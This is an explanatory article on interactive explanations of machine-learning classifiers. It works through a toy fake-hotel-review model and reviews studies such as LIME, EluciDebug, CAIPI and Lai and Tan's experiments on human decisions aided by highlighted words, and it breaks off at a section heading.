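# Interactive explanations for exploring what a machine-learning model has learned

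## What it means to explore a model's patterns

A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions using patterns learned from past examples, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. A classifier is a model that chooses among fixed labels, such as "deceptive" or "genuine" for a hotel review. People who use classifiers often want to know where a prediction came from, and researchers have devised many kinds of explanation. Most are static explanations, which a person can read but not question, such as a review with its most influential words in colour. An interactive explanation lets the person question, change or steer it, for example by deleting a word to see whether the prediction changes. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, proposed that people should be able to explore a model's patterns in this way both while they learn a task and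 while they make decisions.

### A classifier with three words

The classifier in this example is invented and far smaller than any real one. It labels hotel reviews "deceptive", meaning that the writer never stayed at the hotel, or "genuine". A feature is any property of the input that the classifier uses in its calculation. This classifier has three features, each the presence of a particular word. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if the word counts towards "deceptive" and negative if it counts towards "genuine". The weights are +0.9 for "Chicago", +0.4 for "my" and −0.6 for "bathroom". The classifier adds up the weights of the words that occur in a review and labels the review "deceptive" if the total is above zero.

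A review with all three words scores 0.7, so its label is "deceptive". A person can explore the model's patterns by making counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of the review, and checking whether the label changes.

| Version of the review | Sum | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words | 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.6 | 0.7 | deceptive |
| Without "Chicago" | 0.4 − 0.6 | −0.2 | genuine |
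| Without "my" | 0.9 − 0.6 | 0.3 | deceptive |
| Without "bathroom" | 0.9 + 0.4 | 1.3 | deceptive |

Only the deletion of "Chicago" flips the label.

The numbers 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6 are also this review's feature attributions, which are scores for how much and in which direction each part of the input pushed the prediction. In a classifier that only adds up word weights, each word's attribution is its weight, so anyone who has the attributions can fill in the whole table without running the classifier.

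Larger models do more than add, and for them an attribution is an approximation. The method LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many copies of a text with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with more influence for the copies closest to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives the general form of such explanations:

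g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is that feature's attribution, φ₀ is a starting value, and the total approximates the model's output.

This approximation can mislead readers about what happens when a word is deleted. Suppose the invented classifier counts the 0.9 for "Chicago" only when "my" is also in the review. The full review still scores 0.7. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added, so it splits the 0.9 evenly between "Chicago" and "my". "Chicago" gets 0.45, "my" gets 0.85 and "bathroom" keeps −0.6. A reader who subtracts 0.45 from 0.7 will expect the review to score 0.25 without "Chicago" and keep its label, but it actually scores −0.2 and the label flips. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for even mildly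 rich families of models, users of SHAP or similar methods cannot be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at how the model would behave on a changed input, unless strong assumptions are made about the data or the learning algorithm. This is a good reason to let people change the input themselves.

### The pattern without its reason

The person who deleted "Chicago" has learned that this word decides the label in this review. They have learned a surface pattern, which is a link the model uses between a feature and a label, without learning the reason for it. They do not know why a city's name should count against a reviewer, or when it will stop doing so.

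Both gaps matter beyond the toy example because it has a real counterpart. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) took 400 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and paid online workers to write 400 fake ones about the same hotels. Like the invented classifier, their linear classifiers add a constant to a weighted sum and choose the label by the sign of the result. The most accurate version classified 89.8% of reviews correctly. Its heaviest features included "chicago" and "my" on the deceptive side and "bathroom" on the truthful side.

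A plausible reason is that the workers had only a hotel's name and website to go on, and were told to pretend that they worked in its marketing department. Lai and colleagues say that people who imagine a stay tend to mention the city, while real guests mention specific places. Someone who knows this reason can also see where the pattern should fail. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" may just be the city the guest is comparing it with. A fake review by someone who works at the hotel could also mention specific places, such as the bathroom.

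Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, tested both kinds of change. A classifier trained on Chicago hotel reviews was right on 79.9% of New York hotel reviews and 78.5% of Chicago restaurant reviews, but on only 55.0% of reviews of doctors, little better than chance. The researchers also had employees of seven hotels write fake reviews, and found that a lack of spatial detail did not distinguish these from genuine reviews.

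The number 0.9 reflects none of this. Someone could learn exactly how the classifier behaves by deleting and restoring words, and still not know that it would fail on the doctors' reviews. Deleting words tests only the classifier, and predicting that failure also requires facts about the people who write reviews.

### Training the model and training the person

Before anyone can explore a classifier, a developer has to train it. During training, software adjusts the classifier's weights until its labels match the known labels of past reviews as closely as possible. Lai and colleagues trained their classifier on 80% of a set of 1,600 reviews and kept the rest for testing. The weights don't change after training, so deleting "Chicago" from a review changes the review but not the word's weight.

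The training phase trains a person, who studies examples and explanations before having to decide anything. In the prediction phase, the person decides new cases, with or without help from the model. Real-time assistance means predictions or explanations that appear while the person is deciding a case. These terms are easy to confuse, partly because the examples in the 2020 training phase came from the same reviews used to train the model.

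Exploration can teach people more in the training phase than in the prediction phase. In the 2020 study's training phase, participants who studied examples first guessed a label and then saw the true one beside the model's prediction, so they had some way to check a pattern against the facts. In the prediction phase, people don't see the true label, so altering a case can only teach them about the model.

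At first, researchers did little with training phases or interactive explanations. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on people who make decisions with a model's help, and listed five with a training phase and three with interactive explanations.

### Deciding and debugging

An explanation that is useful to the person who builds a model may be of little use to the person who has to act on its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues give a clear case of the first use. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages they had held back for testing. LIME then revealed that it leaned on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in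 the atheism class. A developer who sees this knows what to do: clean the data and train the model again. (One round of cleaning would not have been enough. Without the message headers, the classifier picked up the names of frequent posters.)

A person in the prediction phase cannot refit the weights and has one review in front of them. They need to know whether "Chicago" means the same thing in this review as it did in the reviews the model learned the weight from. Unlike debugging, which succeeds if the model gets better, an explanation for deciding succeeds if the person's decisions get better while the model stays the same.

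The 2020 proposal concerned the person who makes the decision, but other people want to know different things. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, point out that an auditor wants to know whether a model's behaviour complies with the law, while a defendant or loan applicant may care most about the model's mistakes, since those are grounds for an appeal. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, adds the domain expert, who may ask whether a prediction agrees with existing knowledge in the field.

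### Discovery tasks and emulation tasks

How much help that person needs depends on where the true answers come from. In an emulation task, they come from human judgement, which the model imitates. For example, a photograph counts as containing a person if people agree that it does. In a discovery task, the true answers come from events in the world, so a model may find patterns people do not know. A standard example is predicting whether a defendant on bail will be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Spotting fake hotel reviews is also a discovery task, because the truth depends on whether the writer stayed at the hotel.

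People need help mainly with discovery tasks. In an emulation task, their own judgements define the correct answer, and a model mostly saves them work or catches mistakes they make through inattention. In a discovery task, they may perform very poorly. Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge 160 reviews, half of them fake. The students were right on 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the reviews. All three tended to believe the reviews, and one marked fewer than 12% as deceptive.

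Explanations are also hardest to use in these tasks. To judge a pattern, a person draws on task-specific intuition, meaning what they already believe about the task. Chen and colleagues give the example of believing that older people tend not to reoffend, and note that such intuitions can be wrong. Any reader can see that "Posting" has no bearing on atheism, but very few have a settled view on whether "Chicago" has a bearing on lying, so they have little to go on when judging whether the pattern is real or an accident of the data. A formal theory from 2022 addresses why this matters so much. It isn't safe to trust the reasons people come up with, either. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) observes that people readily supply explanations even for incorrect labels.

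The distinction between emulation and discovery tasks is not sharp, and it depends on who is doing the task. In their survey, Lai and colleagues explain that, for a doctor, judging whether a heart rate is abnormal is emulation because the profession sets the standard, while finding prostate cancer on a scan is discovery. A novice may still learn something new from a model that imitates experts.

### Measuring whether it helped

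Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the true answer. It can be measured for a person alone, a model alone, or a person who decides with the model's help. Complementary performance means the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone.

More invented numbers show how demanding this is. Out of 100 reviews, a person alone gets 58 right and the classifier alone gets 86. The person then judges the same reviews while seeing the classifier's predictions. The four names below follow Liu, Lai and Tan's *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021).

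| | Prediction right (86) | Prediction wrong (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | 70: appropriate agreement | 10: overtrust |
| Person disagrees | 16: undertrust | 4: appropriate disagreement |

With two labels, disagreeing with a wrong prediction gives the right answer, so the pair is right on 70 + 4 = 74 reviews. The person has gained 16 points, but the pair is still 12 short of the classifier. In general, the pair's accuracy is the model's accuracy, minus undertrust, plus appropriate disagreement, so the pair beats the model only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce by overruling correct predictions. Someone who agreed with every prediction would score 86, better than this participant, even though their overtrust (agreeing with the model when it is wrong) would be at its maximum of 14. A rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has helped anyone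 think, and overtrust has to be measured separately.

If a task has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI have another way to do better together than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that they may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first, or combine their two numerical estimates into a third.

On average, human-AI pairs do not achieve complementary performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that pairs did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Pairs did better than the stronger partner when that was the person, but worse when it was the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor, found a larger shortfall of 0.35, although pairs beat people working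 alone by 0.53. Results varied widely between studies. Both analyses cover many kinds of AI help, so they provide a baseline for interactive explanations but do not test them.

The remaining measures concern understanding. Objective understanding is how well a person answers test questions about the model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and says what the model will predict, whether or not that prediction is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different prediction. For the invented classifier, a forward simulation question might be what the model predicts for a review with "my" and "bathroom" but no "Chicago" (the answer is "genuine"). The table of deletions answers the counterfactual question.

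Self-reported understanding is how well people feel they understand a model, usually given as a rating. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, measured objective understanding with six test questions and self-reported understanding with ratings of two statements. The two measures can differ because people tend to overestimate how well they understand a model. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which mostly restated facts the participants already had, and concluded that researchers should not rely on users' ratings without also using an objective measure. Its participants knew neither machine learning nor the subject matter, and some evidence suggests that experts' ratings are more informative.

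Even a perfect objective score measures only how well a person knows the model. Someone who has memorised the three weights will pass both simulation tests but still won't know what to make of a New York hotel review that mentions Chicago.

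## Interfaces for probing and correcting models, 2003 to 2020

Before 2020, people could interact with a model in two main ways. They could correct it so that it made different predictions, or probe it by changing inputs and watching how the fixed model responded. Most early research was about correction, and the people making corrections usually already knew the right answers.

### Painting corrections

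The phrase "interactive machine learning" goes back at least to *Interactive machine learning* (2001), which proposed that users should build classifiers themselves, instead of only preparing data for an automatic process, so that their background knowledge would go into the model. Fails and Olsen built a concrete example, a program called Crayons, and described it in two 2003 papers, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* and a different paper with the main title *Interactive machine learning*.

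Crayons was for designers who wanted people to control a computer by moving a hand or a laser pointer in front of a camera. Such an interface needs a classifier that labels every pixel in the image, for example as skin or background. Writing one by hand could take weeks or months, and few designers knew anything about image processing. With Crayons, they worked in a loop:

1. The designer collects sample images and creates a "crayon" for each class, such as Skin and Background, each with its own colour.
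2. The designer paints a few pixels of each class on the first image.
3. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels and uses it to label all the others.
4. The labels appear as a see-through layer over the image, so the designer can see where they are wrong.
5. The designer paints over some of the mistakes and returns to step 3, moving on to the next image once this one looks right.

In one example, the first classifier labels too much of a hand as background. The designer paints more areas as skin, and the next classifier gets most of the hand right but also labels some of the background as skin. One more correction largely fixes that.

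The loop works only if the model trains quickly, and Fails and Olsen set a limit of about three seconds. To meet it, they simplified their learning algorithm, knowing that it would learn less from each example. They reasoned that designers would compensate by correcting the model more often.

Five people used Crayons on four tasks, working on each until their classifier agreed with the researchers' own labels on 98% of pixels. The average time ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, and nobody needed more than seven minutes. People who checked the classifier frequently, painting only a little each time, finished sooner than those who painted a lot before checking. The test was small and had no comparison group, but a difference between minutes and weeks is unlikely to be due to chance.

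People can easily find skin in a photograph, so a designer training a classifier to emulate them can see every mistake at a glance and never needs to know why the classifier made it. In harder tasks, not knowing why becomes a problem. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that users who correct a model this way can only guess at its logic from changes in its behaviour, so they can't easily tell which correction would help most.

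### Explanatory debugging

Suppose Alice moves her colleague Bob's email about hockey into her sports folder. A program that learns only from the move cannot tell whether the email belongs there because of its topic or its sender. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) uses this example and proposes that the program show the reasons for each prediction and let the user correct them directly.

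They set out principles for both explanations and user corrections. Explanations should be sound, so they don't make the model look simpler than it is, and complete, so they leave out nothing the model uses. They should also not overwhelm the reader. Users should be able to make corrections on the explanation itself and undo them easily. The model should always take a correction into account, and the user should see its effect, however small.

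Explanations of a text classifier are hard to make both complete and brief, because the classifier can have thousands of features. The EluciDebug prototype avoided this problem by using a smaller model. Its classifier started with ten words, because tests had shown that using up to 50 made it no more accurate.

EluciDebug looks like an email program that sorts messages into two folders. One panel shows how many messages each folder holds and which words in a message affected the prediction, with more influential words in larger type. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

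Dragging a bar changes the model. The classifier is a naive Bayes model, which estimates how probable each word is in each folder:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

Here F is the number of times word w occurs in the training messages of folder c, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. In an invented example, ten words together occur 90 times in each folder, and "ice" occurs three times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder. Its probabilities are (1 + 3) / (10 + 90) = 0.04 and (1 + 1) / (10 + 90) = 0.02, so it favours hockey two to one. If the user drags the hockey bar up until p is 21, the first probability becomes (21 + 3) / (30 + 90) = 0.20, and "ice" now favours hockey ten to one. Reaching that ratio without the adjustment would have taken many more labelled messages.

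Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Each person had 30 minutes to make a classifier as good as possible at telling hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from ten labelled examples. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

The EluciDebug group's classifiers had an average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both false alarms and misses, of 0.85, against 0.77 for the other group. They did better even though each person labelled only 47 messages on average, against 182 in the other group. This advantage depended on the short word list. When the researchers retrained everyone's classifier using all the words in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. If labels are easy to get, just collecting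 many of them may work better.

The study also tested objective understanding by asking participants to predict how a classifier would sort short messages about swimming and tennis, and to give reasons. Only the reasons counted towards the score. The EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24 and the other group 10.4, a difference of 52%. About three quarters of the gain came from words with no obvious link to either sport, the only part of the test on which the groups differed significantly. The test itself may account for some of this gain, because the researchers let only the EluciDebug group consult a display of the classifier's important words. Most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size, even though EluciDebug had shown this effect in its explanation for each message.

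Direct control over features can also do harm. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied people who chose features for a classifier that labels texts as positive or negative. On average, their changes did not improve the classifier, and could make it overfit, fitting the examples at hand but doing worse on new ones.

### Right for the wrong reasons

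A classifier can give the right label for a bad reason, as the classifier in the previous section did when it relied on the word "Posting" to recognise messages about atheism. A user who only corrects labels cannot fix this, because the label is already right. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which the user corrects the model's reasons as well as its labels.

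Their method, CAIPI, builds on active learning, in which the program asks a user to label the cases the model is likely to learn most from. CAIPI also shows the user the model's predicted label and a LIME explanation of it. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If both the label and the explanation are right, the user does nothing. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts of the input that should not have affected the prediction. For each marked part, CAIPI makes several copies of the case, changing that part but keeping the label. It then adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

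Suppose a classifier correctly labels a fake review "deceptive", LIME highlights "Chicago", and the user marks the word as irrelevant. CAIPI might then add five copies of the review with other words in place of "Chicago", all labelled "deceptive". These give the classifier examples of deceptive reviews without the word, so it will tend to rely on it less.

This correction is only as good as the user's intuition about the task. Teso and Kersting define the features to correct as those that the explanation marks as relevant but the user believes are irrelevant. Anyone can safely believe that "Posting" is irrelevant. But "Chicago" did help separate fake from genuine reviews in Ott and colleagues' data, and a user who "corrected" it could make the classifier less accurate on similar reviews. In a discovery task, a pattern that looks like an error may be what the user needed to learn.

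Another difficulty with active learning is that it picks cases the model is unsure about, so the user mostly sees the model where it is likely to be wrong. Teso and Kersting thought that explanations would help users form a fairer view of the model. They also warned that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, and suggested leaving them out for the first few rounds.

If early impressions stick, the order of the cases could distort a user's trust and the quality of the corrections. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system succeed first later relied on it too much, while those who saw it fail first underestimated it. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested whether the same happens when people can correct explanations. Their 713 participants looked at blurred photographs, each with a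 box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could control when the errors appeared.

In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed level. The quality of the corrections was almost identical in all three groups, but early errors made people slightly more sceptical. On difficult photographs with a misplaced box, the first group's answers overlapped with the box by 19%, against 24% in the other two groups. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and were told in between that the model had been updated. The model's accuracy in the first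 session did not significantly affect how far they agreed with it in the second.

This is encouraging for explanatory interactive learning in tasks like this one. But anyone can recognise a face once they make it out, so participants could check the box against their own judgment. People who don't know what a fake review looks like can't do this, and may depend more on first impressions.

### Tools for probing a fixed model

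By the late 2010s, researchers had also built tools that let users change the input without changing the model.

Krause, Perer and Ng presented Prospector in 2016. A user can pick one case, such as a patient with a predicted risk of diabetes, and see how the prediction would change if one value, such as blood sugar, were higher or lower and everything else stayed the same. The user can then drag that value and see the updated prediction. Krause and colleagues designed it for data scientists, who could use it to spot implausible behaviour, such as a risk that falls when it should rise.

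Gamut, which Hohman and colleagues published in 2019, works only with generalized additive models. These resemble the invented three-word classifier, except that each feature contributes through a curve instead of a single weight. A user can inspect every curve, see how the contributions add up to a particular prediction, and compare two cases side by side. Its designers built it partly to find out what data scientists want to ask about a model.

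Google's What-If Tool, also from 2019, lets a user edit any value in a case and rerun the model, or find the most similar case in the data that received a different prediction. The tool labels this similar case a counterfactual, although it is a real case, not an altered version of the first. The user can also change the score threshold for a "yes" and compare results across groups of people. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) describe it as a tool for machine-learning engineers that needs very little code, but they consider its elaborate interface a barrier for non-technical users.

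The Language Interpretability Tool, which Tenney and colleagues at Google released in 2020, was designed for people who develop and study models that process text. A user can rewrite a sentence, have the software generate altered versions, see which words most affected the output, and run two models on the same sentence.

All four make it easy to create counterfactual inputs, which someone would need to explore a surface pattern. But they mainly serve people who can change the model or the data in response to what they find.

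### Explanation as an exchange

Part of the case for interaction came from research on how people explain things to each other. In *The Structure and Function of Explanations* (2006), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo likened explanations to a currency in which people exchange beliefs. The computer scientist Tim Miller drew on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and argued that most work on explaining models had ignored findings from those fields.

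According to Miller, people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't name the alternative. The person who answers picks one or two causes out of many, depending on what the listener seems to know already. Miller also describes the answer as part of a conversation, so the listener can object or ask a further question.

Suppose a hotel owner asks a moderator why a review was taken down. The moderator says it reads like an advertisement. The owner replies that the guest is a travel writer, and the moderator either gives a second reason or puts the review back. A static explanation would include only the first answer, and it would be the same for an owner who already knew what fake reviews look like as for one who had never seen any.

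This is a fair argument against giving everyone the same fixed explanation, and for tools that let people choose their own comparison. For example, someone can delete "Chicago" from the review in the previous section to see why it was labeled "deceptive" and not "genuine". Baniecki and colleagues take the idea further and treat analyzing a model as a dialogue, in which each explanation raises a question that another kind can answer.

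But software with sliders does not hold a conversation in Miller's sense. It reacts the same way whatever the person already believes, and the person has to think of every question. The moderator also knows things about advertisements and travel writers, whereas the invented classifier has only three weights, so questioning it cannot reveal reasons it does not contain. The way people explain things to each other does not show that they will make better decisions with an interactive tool, and conversation can also persuade people of things that are false. Only experiments can settle whether interaction helps people understand a model, let alone use it well.

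### The student-admission experiment

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested explanation interfaces in an experiment with non-experts. They noted that most existing tools were for data scientists or technically skilled learners, and wanted to know what would help people affected by an algorithm's decisions.

Their algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The researchers made up 100 applicants to match the published statistics of a public university. Two of the researchers then put each applicant into a category, based on their own experience of admissions, and trained a linear model on these decisions, which makes this an emulation task.

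The researchers built four interfaces, all of which showed an applicant's fifteen attributes, such as test scores and grades, and the model's decision. In the interactive versions, participants could change any attribute and see whether the decision changed. In the static versions, they could only browse a fixed set of applicants. The "white-box" versions added a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision, which the "black-box" versions left out. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

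The researchers recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 199 people. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. Participants had no time limit and earned a bonus for correct answers to twelve questions about the model. Five questions tested forward simulation, for example by asking how the model would classify a given applicant. Four asked which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances.

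In any test of this kind, people may answer correctly without having learned anything from the interface, because they already assume, for example, that better grades improve an applicant's chances. For the other three questions, Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. Intuition about admissions doesn't help with that question, so a correct answer has to come from the interface or from luck.

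These are the averages for each group, worked out from the paper's regression results:

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, interactive | 7.50 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |
| Closed, interactive | 6.94 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Open, static | 5.97 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Closed, static | 5.18 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
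| List of attributes only | 4.63 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Interaction helped more than the bar chart did. People who could change attributes but couldn't see inside the model answered about one more question correctly than people who saw the chart but couldn't change anything. Education and technical skill made no detectable difference to how much an interface helped.

The paper slightly overstates two of its results. It reports that all four interfaces improved objective understanding, but the gain from the closed static one was not statistically significant. It also reports that interactive interfaces had an advantage of two questions over static ones, but the averages above give 1.5 for the open versions and 1.8 for the closed ones. The figure of two seems to come from a regression that combines the control group with the closed static group.

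Participants with an interactive interface also spent over four minutes longer than those with the static equivalent. They could look at as many combinations of attributes as they wanted, while the closed static version offered only 20 applicants. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from asking questions and how much from extra time and examples. Later experiments comparing static and interactive interfaces had less consistent results.

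Self-reported understanding only partly followed the test scores. It rose significantly with the interactive interfaces but not with the bar chart, even though the chart improved people's answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have shown people how complicated the model was, or taken so much effort to read that they lost confidence.

Trust did not change. Many participants' comments had little to do with how the model worked. One thought it reliable but was uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Others wanted to make their case to a person, or doubted that an algorithm could recognise an exception. Knowing the weights better wouldn't resolve these objections. It also isn't obvious that better understanding should raise trust, since a person who understands a model better may find more to distrust.

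The participants learned to predict a model that imitated two researchers, but they did not have to decide on any applications themselves. The study did not measure whether this made them better at choosing students or at noticing when the model had chosen badly.

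## Highlighted words and the proposal of 2020

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether explanations improve people's own decisions. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones.

### Blue words

Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them fake. The set combined the 800 positive reviews that Ott and colleagues had started with and 800 negative ones from a later study. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the set correctly labeled 87% of the other 320 reviews.

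They then recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, 80 for each version of the interface. Each worker practised on three reviews and judged 20 from the test set. In some versions, the ten words with the heaviest weights were blue, either all in one shade or darker for heavier words. The colour did not show whether a word counted towards "deceptive" or "genuine", since that would have hinted at the prediction. Another version showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data. The rest showed the predicted label, either alone or with something extra. Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis that covers this study and its successor, gives the averages:

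| What people saw with the review | Accuracy | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | | |
| Two similar reviews | 54.4% | | |
| Blue words, one shade | 55.9% | | |
| Blue words, shaded by weight | 57.6% | | |
| Predicted label | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Label and randomly shaded words | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
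| Label and words shaded by weight | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Label and "approximately 87%" accuracy | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

Without help, people did about as well as chance. Highlighting words in blue, with no other help, raised accuracy by five or six percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain from showing similar reviews was not significant. The practice reviews may explain part of the gain from highlighting. One of the three was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for reviews with the most "My's" and "I's". Lai and Tan suspected that the highlights might not have helped at all without the practice reviews.

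The predicted label helped more, and shading words made people follow it more often. But shading raised agreement with right predictions by 14.3 points and with wrong ones by 14.1, so it did almost nothing to help people tell the two apart. Accuracy rose because the classifier was usually right. Shading words at random produced nearly two thirds of the overall rise in agreement, although shading them by their real weights raised agreement significantly more.

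People were just as easily swayed by accuracy figures. When Lai and Tan falsely told them that the classifier was 50% accurate, no better than chance, they still followed its predictions more than when they saw no figure. The effect largely disappeared when the statement added that this meant the classifier was correct 5 times out of 10.

Lai and Tan concluded that they had shown explanations without teaching people to use them. They suggested tutorials, as well as narratives that would explain why a word was highlighted.

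### A lesson before the decisions

Two years later, Lai and colleagues built the tutorials in the study that led them to propose interactive explanations. They used the same 1,600 reviews and a similar linear classifier, which correctly classified 86.3% of the test reviews.

One tutorial was a list of guidelines drawn from research on fake reviews. Participants had to keep the list open for at least 30 seconds. According to the list, fake reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. They also contain more verbs, more superlatives and stronger emotion. Genuine reviews use more concrete language and are more specific about where things are.

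The other kind of tutorial consisted of ten example reviews. After the participant guessed a review's label, the screen showed the true and predicted labels. It also highlighted the review's ten most heavily weighted words, using red for "deceptive", green for "genuine" and darker shades for heavier weights. The researchers call these signed highlights, as opposed to unsigned highlights such as the blue words in the earlier study.

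One example review thanks a hotel for making Chicago "a wonderful stay". Its red words are "ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and its green words are "on", "that" and "very". A note under the review lists the red words as associated with deceptive reviews but does not explain why.

Another weakness of the examples was that participants could learn which words the classifier relied on but never saw it fail. All ten came from the reviews used to train it, on which a classifier does better than on new ones, and it happened to be right about every one. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag later chose examples specifically to teach people when to rely on a model.

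### Choosing ten examples

Ten reviews can contain only a small part of what a classifier has learned, so the choice of reviews could matter. Lai and colleagues compared random examples with two selection rules. Both rules start by scoring how important each word is across all the training reviews:

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of word j's weight in review i, or zero if the word is not among that review's ten highlighted words. A word is therefore important if it has a large weight, is highlighted often, or both. Suppose "Chicago" is highlighted with a weight of 0.9 in each of four reviews, and "my" with a weight of 0.4 in each of ten. Their scores are √3.6 ≈ 1.9 and √4 = 2.0, so "my" is slightly more important despite its lower weight.

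SP-LIME, a rule from Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper, looks for the set S of at most ten reviews that maximises

Σⱼ cⱼIⱼ, where cⱼ = 1 if word j is highlighted in at least one review in S, and 0 otherwise.

A word counts only the first time it appears, so the rule favours sets that cover many important words.

Covering a word once may not be enough for someone to remember it. Research on education has found that people remember things better when they meet them again after a gap, so Lai and colleagues devised a spaced-repetition rule, which maximises

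Σⱼ uⱼIⱼ, where uⱼ = 1 if (last position of word j) − (first position of word j) ≥ 3, and 0 otherwise.

The positions are those of the reviews in which the word is highlighted. A word highlighted in reviews 1 and 5 counts, because 5 − 1 = 4, but one highlighted in reviews 1 and 3 does not, because 3 − 1 = 2. A word that appears only once does not count either.

Here is an invented tutorial of five reviews, with "bathroom" as a third word:

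| Word | Importance | Highlighted in reviews | Adds under SP-LIME | Adds under spaced repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1.9 | 1 and 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| my | 2.0 | 1 and 3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| bathroom | 1.7 | 4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.6 | 1.9 |

If the third and fourth reviews swap places, "my" appears in reviews 1 and 4 and now counts under spaced repetition, raising the spaced-repetition total to 3.9. The SP-LIME total stays at 5.6 because SP-LIME ignores order.

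Checking every possible set of ten reviews would take far too long. With SP-LIME, a program can instead keep adding whichever review raises the total most, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. This guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a new review can add less when the set already covers more words. Spaced repetition does not have this property, because a word adds nothing when it first appears but may add its full value the second time.

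### Sixteen people thinking aloud

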